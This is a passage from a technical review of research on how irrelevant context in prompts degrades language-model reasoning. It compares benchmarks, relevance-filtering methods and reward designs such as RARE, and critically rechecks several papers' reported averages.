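Chan and colleagues summarise each model by its "filtering gain", the change in weak cues rejected minus the change in good evidence accepted. A model can therefore score higher by missing good evidence. Kimi-K2-Thinking has a filtering gain of 11.1 points, although it rejected fewer weak cues and accepted less good evidence.

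### Models before and after reasoning training

Training for reasoning may change how a model treats distractors, regardless of the prompt. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* compares vision-language models, which take both images and text, with reasoning models built on the same architecture. Its benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 questions about images. An image generator added something true but irrelevant to each image, and people checked that the correct answer hadn't changed.

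Five of the reasoning models come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Qwen3-VL-8B has a version of each kind:

| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Answers that mention the distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| MMR1 | 8.1 | 31.4 |
| MM-Eureka | 9.7 | 21.9 |
| R1-OneVision | 10.7 | 25.1 |
| Vision-R1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| OpenVLThinker | 12.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, without reasoning training | 1.2 | 37.5 |
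| Qwen3-VL, reasoning version | 4.0 | 38.9 |

Every reasoning model lost more accuracy than its counterpart. Blur, noise and similar damage to the same images did not produce this pattern, so the reasoning models weren't simply worse at handling altered images.

Most of the reasoning models also mentioned the distractor more often, especially in wrong answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL mentioned it in 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones, compared with 51% and 35% for the non-reasoning version. The paper concludes that distractors often enter the reasoning and lead it to the wrong answer.

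The differences between models suggest that mentioning the distractor is a poor sign of harm. Of the five models built on Qwen2.5-VL, MMR1 mentioned it most often but lost the least accuracy. Vision-R1 mentioned it exactly as often as the original model but lost nearly twice as much accuracy. Both versions of Qwen3-VL mentioned it more often than any other model in the table and lost the least accuracy. A model may mention the distractor, or attend to it, in order to rule it out, and a longer answer has more room for that.

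All the models received the same open-ended prompt, so the originals could write out steps too. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the training, which may have changed more than the reasoning. R1-OneVision, for example, was already 8 points less accurate than the original model on the clean images. The results are good evidence that several ways of training small models to reason made them easier to distract. They don't show that the written steps were responsible, or that the same happens in larger models. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points and the older GPT-4o lost 7.5, but the two differ in many ways besides reasoning.

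### Irrelevant text that cuts the checking short

A distractor can also do harm without any step using it. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five of the reasoning models they tested wrote less and got fewer answers right:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy, after Shakespeare (%) |
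|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8 | 70.8 |

Rodionov and colleagues read reasoning chains from another model, Qwen3-32B, and found no confusion about the task. The chains included a brief remark that the plays were irrelevant, then went on to the problem.

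The chains became shorter mainly because the model did less checking. On 500 easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer about 12% sooner with the plays in the prompt, but the part of the chain after that answer was 36% shorter.

To test whether the plays caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took almost finished chains, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases without the plays, 26% with 128 tokens of them, and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the continuations without the plays and 5% with the longest passage. The preceding steps were the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

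The researchers then added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the chains that models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them.

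This is direct evidence that further steps can catch errors, and that irrelevant text makes checking less frequent and less effective. But the errors were ordinary mathematical ones, so the experiment doesn't show that an extra check would help a model notice a distractor it had already built into its solution.

A model can reason much less with little loss of accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, on difficult science questions that followed an unrelated question in the same chat. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

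### How all these results can hold

The kind of distractor explains part of the disagreement. A passage of Shakespeare contains nothing to calculate with, so a model spends only a sentence on it. Models wrote more when given NoisyBench's hard negatives, which resembled the problem. A false definition affects the reasoning more, because a model that accepts it can use it in every later step. So reasoning can become shorter with one distractor and longer with another, and accuracy can fall in both cases.

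The task determines what the extra steps have to work on. In the counting questions, once the model had the total, there was little left to think about except the distractors. An olympiad problem leaves plenty of work after the first attempt at an answer, including finding mistakes. Extra reasoning is therefore more likely to link distractors to the answer on an easy question and to correct an error on a hard one.

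Training also affects whether reasoning helps. A step-by-step prompt made GPT-4o better at rejecting weak cues, while training small vision models to reason made them worse at ignoring irrelevant pictures, though these are different interventions on different models. Training that rewards only a correct final answer, on problems where every detail is useful, does little to teach a model to ignore irrelevant details. That could explain the Distract-Bench results, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

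The counting experiment, in which the Claude models did worse when the researchers requested more reasoning, is still the strongest evidence for the explanation, one of the three, that steps *create* spurious links. Small models clearly carry forward a wrong calculation inserted into their chain, and larger ones often correct it. But using an irrelevant fact is a different kind of mistake, and a model could be good at spotting one and bad at spotting the other.

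An experiment on the kiwi problem could distinguish between the explanations by changing the prompt and the written step independently. Researchers would take a chain that subtracts the five small kiwis, cut it after the subtraction, and have the model continue with the remark about size either kept in the prompt or removed. They would do the same with a chain that correctly reaches 190, cutting it just before it states the total. If the model kept the subtraction after the remark was removed, the written step would be causing the error to persist. If the model was given the correct chain and still subtracted five whenever the remark was present, the prompt would be affecting the answer directly.

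## Filtering out irrelevant context before reasoning

Relevance filtering passes only the relevant parts of the prompt to the step that answers the question, so the model can't base its reasoning on irrelevant remarks that have been removed. An alternative that uses less compute is to leave the remarks in place and tell the model to ignore them.

An invented problem shows how the methods differ. Nadia fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. Her brother buys 15 rolls from another bakery. How many rolls does Nadia have left? She has 6 × 12 − 50 = 22 rolls left. A model that also subtracts her brother's 15 rolls answers 7.

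### Telling the model to ignore it

Shi and colleagues put two sentences before the worked example in their prompts. The first, "Solve grade school math problems", made no significant difference by itself, but the second, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", did. With this instruction, the model would still receive the sentence about Nadia's brother and would have to judge its relevance while solving her problem.

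On GSM-IC, the instruction raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% for code-davinci-002 and from 68.4% to 71.3% for text-davinci-003, both OpenAI models from 2022. The models had scored 95.0% and 80.0% on the original problems, so the instruction recovered about a quarter of the accuracy each had lost to the irrelevant sentence. On questions about football reports, which naturally contain irrelevant details, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. It seemed to do little harm on ordinary GSM8K problems, where accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points, depending on the prompting method.

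In later tests, however, the instruction made no significant difference on the medical exam questions described earlier, and it lowered accuracy in most comparisons in the next experiment.

### Judging each clause before solving

*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into three prompts. In the first, the model breaks the problem into clauses and gives a reason for keeping or rejecting each one. For Nadia's problem, it should decide that the trays give the starting number, that the sale reduces it, and that her brother's purchase from another bakery doesn't affect it. The second prompt asks the model to rewrite the problem without the rejected clause, and the third asks for the solution. The second prompt is necessary because the model often summarises the irrelevant clause instead of copying it, so a program can't delete it by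 matching the text.

Jiang and colleagues took 500 GSM8K problems and added sentences that were closer to the subject than those in GSM-IC. Some contained a number, and others an opinion, such as a seller's belief about how many shirts a day would maximise profit. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model and prompting method | Original problem | With distractor | Told to ignore it | Clause filtered out |
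|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain of thought | 79.3 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, "step by step" | 75.6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, least-to-most | 73.4 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, chain of thought | 77.8 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, "step by step" | 77.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, least-to-most | 75.9 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 72.4 |

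Filtering recovered between 42% and 85% of the lost accuracy. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models that followed the instruction without any analysis also ignored facts needed for the answer, because the distractors were so closely related to the subject.

The experiment also tested whether models are misled because they can't recognise a distractor. With chain-of-thought prompting, the distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one 538 times. When asked separately which information was irrelevant, the model identified the distractor in 70% of those cases, compared with about 73% to 75% of all cases. Its ability to identify a distractor therefore had little to do with whether the distractor misled it. This supports a separate filtering step, since the model could often identify the distractor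 when asked but didn't apply that judgment while solving the problem.

Every altered problem had exactly one distractor, and six of the ten worked examples came from GSM-IC, so both the problems and the examples favoured removing something. Jiang and colleagues give no accuracy for filtering on the original problems, where the right decision is to remove nothing.

### Rewriting the prompt

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had the model rewrite the prompt instead of judging it clause by clause. The name refers to the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). If x is the original prompt, the method has two steps:

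1. The model writes a new version, x′, that contains only the relevant material.
2. The model answers from x′ and never sees x.

The rewriting prompt for arithmetic instructs the model to "extract the part that is related and useful" and to state the question separately. Nadia's problem would become "Nadia fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls", followed by the question of how many rolls she has left.

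Weston and Sukhbaatar used Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat both to rewrite each problem and to answer it. On GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. With randomly chosen distractors, the gain was about 12 points. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

They also tested factual questions in which the user added a tentative opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". Accuracy was 62.8% with the opinions in the prompt, 80.3% after rewriting and 82.0% when the original prompts contained no opinions. Giving the model both the rewritten prompt and the original lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 74.5%, so discarding the original text accounted for much of the benefit. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues found that causal chains drawn from stories stopped helping on reverse stories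 when the prompt also included the story.

Discarding the original can also make answers worse. When the user's tentative suggestion was correct, the unfiltered model did better than it did with no suggestion, and rewriting removed that advantage. Weston and Sukhbaatar accepted this loss because they wanted answers free from the user's influence. But a guess from someone who knows the subject is evidence, which a filter that removes every opinion would discard.

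Rewriting can also damage the text it keeps. Weaker models sometimes cut off long passages while copying them, although Weston and Sukhbaatar didn't measure how often. In Nadia's problem, dropping the word "each" would change the total from 72 rolls to 12. Copying also takes time and computation, especially when most of a long prompt is relevant.

### Long prompts with many distractors

These methods had to handle one added sentence in a short problem. *Lost in the Noise* tested Corpus-in-Context prompting on NoisyBench, where most distractors were thousands of tokens long. This method is meant to get a model to find and use information in a long prompt. For the two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, it changed the ordinary mean score by at most 1.2 points in any noisy setting.

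The alignment questions account for the whole gain that makes the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B seem to be an exception. On the other eight datasets, its average with hard negatives fell from 17.7 to 16.4. Its published average rose from 6.3 to 14.4, but that is again a harmonic mean, and the ordinary mean rose only from 26.8 to 33.2.

The NoisyBench paper also tested three methods of context engineering, or managing what goes into a model's prompt. GEPA repeatedly revises the instructions, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps an external memory, and Agentic Context Engineering organises the context as a playbook. None noticeably improved robustness. They often removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed. The paper notes that these methods use language models to manage the context, so distractors can mislead those models too. None of the three simply filters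 the context, as the System 2 Attention prompt does, so these results don't show how well that kind of rewriting would work on NoisyBench.

Filtering may be difficult partly because removing most of the distractors isn't enough. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hid a passage containing the answer among hard distractors and easier ones, then varied the mix. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B and a 128,000-token prompt, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

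Their explanation starts from the fact that attention weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. If hard distractors make up a share p of the distracting text, the weight on the passage with the answer is

weight = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a and b are the amounts of competition if all the distracting text were easy or all of it hard, and c is the competition from the rest of the prompt. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, b was about 340 times a when the easy text was repeated filler. With 10% hard distractors, they account for 0.1 × 340 = 34 units of competition and the filler for 0.9, so the hard ones already receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. Adding more makes comparatively little difference.

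Gao and colleagues then chose which passages to remove, which is equivalent to testing a filter that never deletes the answer. One prompt began with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and they removed only hard distractors. Another began with 20% hard distractors and 80% random passages, and they removed only random passages. As the prompts shrank from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both, although the first had lost about four-fifths of its hard distractors and the second had lost none. Most of this improvement therefore came from shortening the text. Removing hard distractors had a clear advantage over removing random passages only at 27,000 tokens, when the first prompt had almost no hard distractors left.

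The two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small and date from 2024, so newer models may not show the same pattern. But the result explains how a filter could work well on GSM-IC and poorly on a long prompt. A filter that removes 80% of distractors leaves none in most one-distractor problems, but it leaves twenty in a prompt with a hundred hard distractors. Gao and colleagues recommend making the search more selective, so that fewer hard distractors enter the prompt.

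*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure combining selective search with a strict filter. A search tool picks the most promising chunks of text, the model quotes the relevant spans, and a new model call receives only the quotations and the question. The paper recommends reporting the filter's recall (how much of the necessary material it keeps) separately from final-answer accuracy. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from a missing fact or from bad reasoning.

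### Why judging relevance can be as hard as solving the problem

The sentence about Nadia's brother is easy to reject because he never touches her rolls. A sentence saying that Nadia planned to fill two more trays but ran out of flour would be harder to reject, because it is about her own trays and rolls, and rejecting it requires working out that the extra rolls never existed. A sentence saying that a customer bought 10 of the 50 rolls and then returned them would look similar, but the answer would depend on it.

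*DAGGER* (2026) uses distractors of this kind in Bangla maths problems, including planned actions that nobody carried out and operations that someone later reversed. These distractors refer to the people and objects already in the problem, so a filter that checks for unfamiliar names or a change of subject won't detect them.

Some evidence from models' internal computation suggests that judging relevance is part of solving a problem. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math Reasoning*, divide this computation on word problems into four stages: recognising the type of problem, planning the operations, assigning numbers to them and calculating. They trace the damage from an irrelevant clause to the planning stage. If a model determines whether a clause matters during planning, a filter has to do much of the same planning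 before the solving starts, and it may make the same mistake.

When there are many documents, relevance can also depend on something the filter hasn't read yet. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of how many people Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. In the log of the ship that carries Dracula to England, the captain writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse tied to the wheel. Only the two documents together show that the captain died. StructRAG, an existing method, discarded the captain's plan because nothing yet showed that it mattered, so it missed his death.

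### Reading the documents twice

The system in *Realize What Matters*, called R3Con, lets the model revise its judgments of relevance:

1. The model summarises what each document contributes to the question.
2. It rereads each original document alongside the first summaries of all the others, and writes a new summary. It doesn't see its own earlier summary of that document, which might have missed something.
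3. It designs a structure for the information, such as a table of deaths with the victim, cause and evidence, and returns to the original documents to fill it in.
4. A coding agent answers the question from the summaries and the structure.

In the second round, the model already has information from the log when it reads the newspaper report, so it can identify the corpse. R3Con found all 13 victims, while each of the nine methods Theologitis and colleagues compared it with missed some. They chose this question as an illustration, so the benchmark results are better evidence. Using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, R3Con scored 70.6% on CorpusQA, where a question can require hundreds of documents, compared with 50.8% for the best of the nine. On Loong, another test of reasoning across documents, it scored 37.4% compared with 29.0%, but its advantage on Loong's legal cases was only 0.03 points.

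Without the two rounds of summaries, R3Con's accuracy fell to 52.6% on CorpusQA and 24.0% on Loong. The drop is large, but it doesn't reflect filtering alone, because the summaries also help the model fill in the table and are passed to the agent that answers. Neither benchmark inserts distractors into otherwise clean prompts, so the results don't show how many spurious links the method prevents.

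In the closest available test to an unfiltered comparison, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, received the CorpusQA documents in a folder and chose what to read. Using Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model than R3Con's, it scored 70%, compared with 71% for R3Con. The run cost $1,625, while R3Con's cost $439. Careful selection of context may therefore let a cheaper model match a stronger one, even if it adds little accuracy for the stronger model.

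### When a filter does more harm than good

A filter helps if the errors it prevents outnumber those it causes. In an invented example, a model is right on 0.90 of clean problems and 0.78 of problems with a distractor. A filter removes the distractor 80% of the time. If it never deleted anything else, accuracy would be

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.876

Now suppose that the filter also deletes a necessary fact in a share d of problems, whether or not it removes the distractor, and that the model always fails without that fact. Accuracy becomes (1 − d) × 0.876. This is higher than the unfiltered 0.78 only if

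d < 1 − 0.78 / 0.876 ≈ 0.11

so the filter helps if it deletes a necessary fact in fewer than about 11% of problems.

This limit assumes that every prompt has a distractor. On a prompt without one, the filter has nothing to gain, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × (1 − d). With d at 5%, that is a loss of 4.5 points. If a share q of prompts contain a distractor, the filter improves overall accuracy only when

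d < 0.096q / (0.90 − 0.024q)

| Prompts with a distractor | The filter helps if it deletes a necessary fact in fewer than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.0% of problems |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

Jiang and colleagues measured rates that can replace some of the invented ones. Their method identified the distractor in 78.9% of problems, flagged other information instead in 2.2%, and found nothing irrelevant in 18.9%. If flagging other information always causes failure, the same kind of calculation predicts 72% accuracy for GPT-3.5-Turbo with chain-of-thought prompting, fairly close to the 74.9% it scored. The calculation also predicts 72% for the 16k version, which scored only 64.8%, so filtering can cause losses that these rates don't capture.

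With the invented accuracies, a deletion rate of 2.2% would be acceptable only if more than about a fifth of prompts contained a distractor. But the 2.2% comes from problems that all contained one, and a filter designed to find irrelevant text might delete necessary facts more often when there is none.

The calculation also assumes that the distractors the filter misses are no more harmful than the others. They could easily be more harmful, since whatever leads the filter to keep a remark may also lead the solver to use it. In the invented example, the distractor causes errors on 12% of problems. If those were all among the 20% of problems where the filter missed the distractor, removing it from the other 80% would prevent no errors.

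Jiang and colleagues argue that the opposite happened in their test, because models still correctly answered 45% to 57% of the problems with missed distractors. But accuracy on the whole unfiltered set was 50% to 57%, so the missed distractors seem to have been about as harmful as the average distractor.

### Why a filter can't remove a confounder

Filtering works on the kiwi problem because the remark about size isn't needed to solve it, but a confounder has to stay in the prompt. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, Y occurred in 68% of cases with X and 32% of those without it, and the difference was entirely due to their common cause, Z. If someone asks whether X causes Y, a filter might delete the figures for Z because the question doesn't mention it. The answering step would then receive only the 68% and 32%, and couldn't adjust for Z. A causal critique of its reasoning could point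 out that a common cause might be missing, but couldn't restore the deleted figures.

A filter can even create a false correlation by selecting on a collider. Suppose a prompt contains notes on all 1,000 children in the earlier school example, and the question is whether talent for maths goes with talent for music. A filter might keep only the notes that mention at least one of the talents, which leaves the same 750 children the school admitted. Every remaining note is accurate and relevant, but the model would conclude that each talent makes the other less likely, when the two are unrelated among all 1,000 children.

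## Training models to disregard irrelevant context

Training changes the model so that it ignores distractors while it solves the problem, whereas a relevance filter adds a step to every prompt without changing the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide what to reward.

### What a reward for the final answer misses

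Suppose a model has to work out how many years a mill ran before it closed in 1980. The prompt includes the mill's opening year, 1930, and a distractor, the opening year of a neighbouring mill, 1940. The answer is 50 years.

*Lost in the Noise* uses a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares several attempts at the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The experiments used three attempts per question. For the mill, they might be:

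| Attempt | Year used | Answer | Reward for answer only | Compared with average | Reward for answer and source | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right mill, right sum | 1930 | 50 | 1 | +0.33 | 2 | +0.67 |
| Wrong mill, lucky mistake | 1940 | 50 | 1 | +0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Right mill, wrong sum | 1930 | 40 | 0 | −0.67 | 1 | −0.33 |

If training rewards only the final answer, it encourages the attempt that got the answer by luck as much as the one that reasoned soundly. It most strongly discourages the attempt that chose the right fact but then made a mistake. Adding a point for using the right source leaves the lucky attempt with a below-average score.

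An outcome reward scores only the final answer, but it can still teach a model to avoid distractors if using them usually produces wrong answers. It works less well when the model can often guess correctly, as in multiple-choice questions. A model can also earn full reward by giving an answer it learned earlier, without using the relevant part of the prompt.

### NoisyInstruct and the Rationale-Aware Reward

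NoisyInstruct is the training dataset in *Lost in the Noise*. Its questions come from a dataset that NVIDIA used to train its Nemotron Nano 2 models, and they cover mathematics, programming, science, conversation, safety and several languages. Each example asks for an answer from one of four kinds of prompt:

- the question alone
- the question and a hint
- the question and a distractor
- the question, a distractor and a hint

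A language model wrote the hints in the style of an encyclopedia article. Each hint gives useful information without giving the answer. For example, the hint for a problem about two tangents to a parabola explains that each tangent meets the curve at exactly one point, but leaves the algebra to the solver. The distractors are the same three kinds as in NoisyBench.

The Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE, adds a score for finding the useful information:

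1. The model reasons about the prompt and writes an answer.
2. In a section marked as a reference, it copies or paraphrases the information that helped.
3. A second language model, the judge, compares that section with the correct reference and awards 1 or 0.
4. The training combines this score with the rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.

Whether training discourages the lucky attempt depends on the weights, which the paper doesn't state. If a correct answer earns 1 and a correct reference earns w, the three attempts about the mill earn 1 + w, 1 and w, for an average of (2 + 2w) / 3. The lucky attempt earns 1, which is below that average only if w is greater than 0.5. With a smaller weight, training would still encourage it.

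RARE also scores what the model cites, which may differ from what it used. In a printed answer to a physics question, the trained model worked out the result and then wrote a reference that just repeated the calculation. A model could likewise cite Oliver's three daily kiwi counts correctly and still subtract the five small kiwis.

### Four versions of each model

The researchers used NoisyBench to test four versions of each of three models from 2025. The first version had no further training. The second had supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to write both the answer and the reference. The other two had reinforcement learning, one with the outcome reward alone and the other with RARE added.

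The published averages are again harmonic means. Ordinary means, calculated from the scores on the eleven datasets, are:

| Model and distractor | No training | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 46.6 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chat | 43.0 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
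| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 36.2 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chat | 37.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negative | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 52.6 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random chat | 53.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negative | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

RARE scored highest in all nine rows, but its advantage over the outcome reward alone was a modest 0.3 to 3.7 points. The rows come from only three models, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

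Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score in seven of the nine rows. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. Cutting training examples off at 8,192 tokens may also have lowered scores by removing parts of some questions or answers.

One printed failure after supervised fine-tuning had little to do with the distractors. In the question, a counsellor is seeing a Polish student and a Thai student, one of whom is under pressure from parents to change subject. The model has to identify whose parents are too controlling. The prompt doesn't include that information, so the correct response is "unknown". The model wrote that the added documents were probably irrelevant, but then wrote that the context described the Thai student as struggling with their parents, which it did not.

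To explain why RARE helped, the paper plots the share of "distracted" chains of thought during training. The share fell steadily with RARE while the outcome reward rose. The paper doesn't give numerical values for the share or explain how chains were classified as distracted, so the graph supports this explanation only in a general way.

### Checking the averages

The largest published gain for Qwen3-4B is wrong. For random documents, *Lost in the Noise* gives RARE an average of 55.5, which is 55.4% above the untrained model's 35.7. The reciprocals of the eleven scores in that row add up to 0.2464, so the harmonic mean is

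11 / 0.2464 ≈ 44.6

and the gain is 25%. The ordinary mean is 51.0, so a switch between the two kinds of average doesn't explain the error. The abstract of the *Lost in the Noise* version on the ICLR 2026 conference site repeats the general claim for RARE without giving this figure.

Much of the remaining advantage on random documents comes from one dataset, the logic problems of BBEH-Mini. Qwen3-4B scored 33.4 on them with RARE and 15.9 with the outcome reward alone. Without that dataset, the harmonic means are 46.2 and 44.4, respectively. With random chat instead of random documents, RARE had no advantage on the same problems (21.8 compared with 22.1).

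The harmonic mean also exaggerates the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The paper reports that RARE raised the model's harmonic mean with hard negatives by 306%, from 6.3 to 25.6, while the ordinary mean rose by 58%. Most of the increase in the harmonic mean comes from one dataset, the retail part of TauBench, where the score rose from 0.8 to 7.2. With random documents, supervised fine-tuning raised the ordinary mean by 5 points but lowered the harmonic mean from 11.6 to 8.9, because the retail score dropped from 1.7 to 1.1.

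A further problem is that the paper's two results tables give different untrained scores for Qwen3-4B, although the paper states that the same version was tested on NoisyBench and then trained. With random documents, the untrained model scored 60.0 on the AIME mathematics competition in the benchmark results but 18.7 in the training results. After training with RARE, it scored 28.8, which is less than half the untrained score in the benchmark results.

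Using the benchmark results as the starting point, most of the improvement disappears:

| Distractor | Untrained, benchmark results | Untrained, training results | Trained with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 49.0 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Random chat | 51.4 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| Hard negative | 40.3 | 34.4 | 42.9 |

The training results may come from an earlier version of Qwen3-4B or from runs with a lower limit on answer length. Either way, the comparison between training methods would still be fair, but the trained model's results would not reliably show how much RARE adds to the stronger model. The two sets of untrained scores for R1-Distill-Llama-8B do match.

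### New distractors and clean prompts

The NoisyBench tests used new distractors, but mostly of the kinds in the training data. For training, the researchers took random documents and chats from collections not used in the test, but wrote hard negatives by the same procedure. On a scale where identical texts score 100%, the average similarity between training and test distractors was 15.1% for random documents, 17.3% for chats and 31.4% for hard negatives. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the test material, but it doesn't show that they could handle a kind of distractor they had never seen.

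RARE's gains carried over to text much longer than the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Those prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long, while most of the test distractors exceeded 12,000. On the three question-answering datasets, which came with their own hard negatives rather than ones the researchers had generated, RARE raised the average score by 3.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 14.3 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 4.9 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

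According to the paper, training with RARE increased accuracy on clean prompts, perhaps because NoisyInstruct includes examples without distractors. This makes the other results harder to interpret. If a model improves by 5 points both with and without distractors, it has become better at the tasks, but distractors still lower its accuracy by as many points as before.

Part of the gains could come from general improvement at mathematics, which was in the training data. The outcome reward alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on the AIME competition by 9 to 13 points in each of the three noisy settings. The GSM-DC experiment in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* separates general improvement from resistance to distractors more clearly, because training with many distractors greatly raised accuracy on problems that contained them but barely changed it on clean ones.

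### Replacing familiar events with letters

RARE rewards a model for selecting the right information, which doesn't help if the model then draws a causal conclusion the information can't support. Such conclusions can come from the model's knowledge of familiar events. A model trained on many statements that smoking causes lung cancer may give that answer even when a question describes a different causal graph.

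Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, try to remove this influence by hiding what the events are. They describe a question with the graph

E → X ← S → Y

where E is the events, S is the logical structure, X is the text of the question and Y is the reasoning and answer. The structure determines the answer, and the events should make no difference. But X is a collider, and the texts a model learns from combine certain events with certain structures far more often than others. The model can therefore learn to predict the answer from the events alone.

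Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a question and replaces each with a placeholder.
2. A program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder.
3. The model trains on the rewritten question, with its reasoning and answer.

One question states that a husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and that the wife also affects the clock. The alarm rings 42% of the time if the husband doesn't set it and 51% if he does. The task is to decide whether setting it makes ringing more likely. The rewritten version might remove any hint of an alarm clock by saying that K affects R and D, that R affects D, and that D occurs 42% of the time without K and 51% with it. The answer is yes in both versions because the difference is 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09.

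Because the letters are random, they carry no information about the answer. In Gui and Ji's notation, the prediction becomes

P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(Y | s) P(s | X)

so the model works out which structure s the question has, then answers from that structure. The random assignment is important. When the researchers assigned letters in alphabetical order instead, the model learned faster at first but ended up considerably less accurate. New questions go through the same rewriting before the model answers them.

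### Results on familiar, swapped and invented events

Gui and Ji trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model released in 2024, on two benchmarks with yes-or-no or true-or-false answers. CLadder's questions are about causal graphs with given probabilities. PrOntoQA's questions require deductions from simple rules, such as that every cat is a feline. The training questions used familiar events, while the test questions used familiar events, events swapped to contradict common sense, or invented words.

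Accuracy for models trained to write their reasoning, in per cent, was:

| Benchmark and training examples | Method | Familiar | Swapped | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 | Ordinary | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 100 | Letters | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | Ordinary | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | Letters | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| CLadder, 100 | Ordinary | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
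| CLadder, 100 | Letters | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | Ordinary | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | Letters | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

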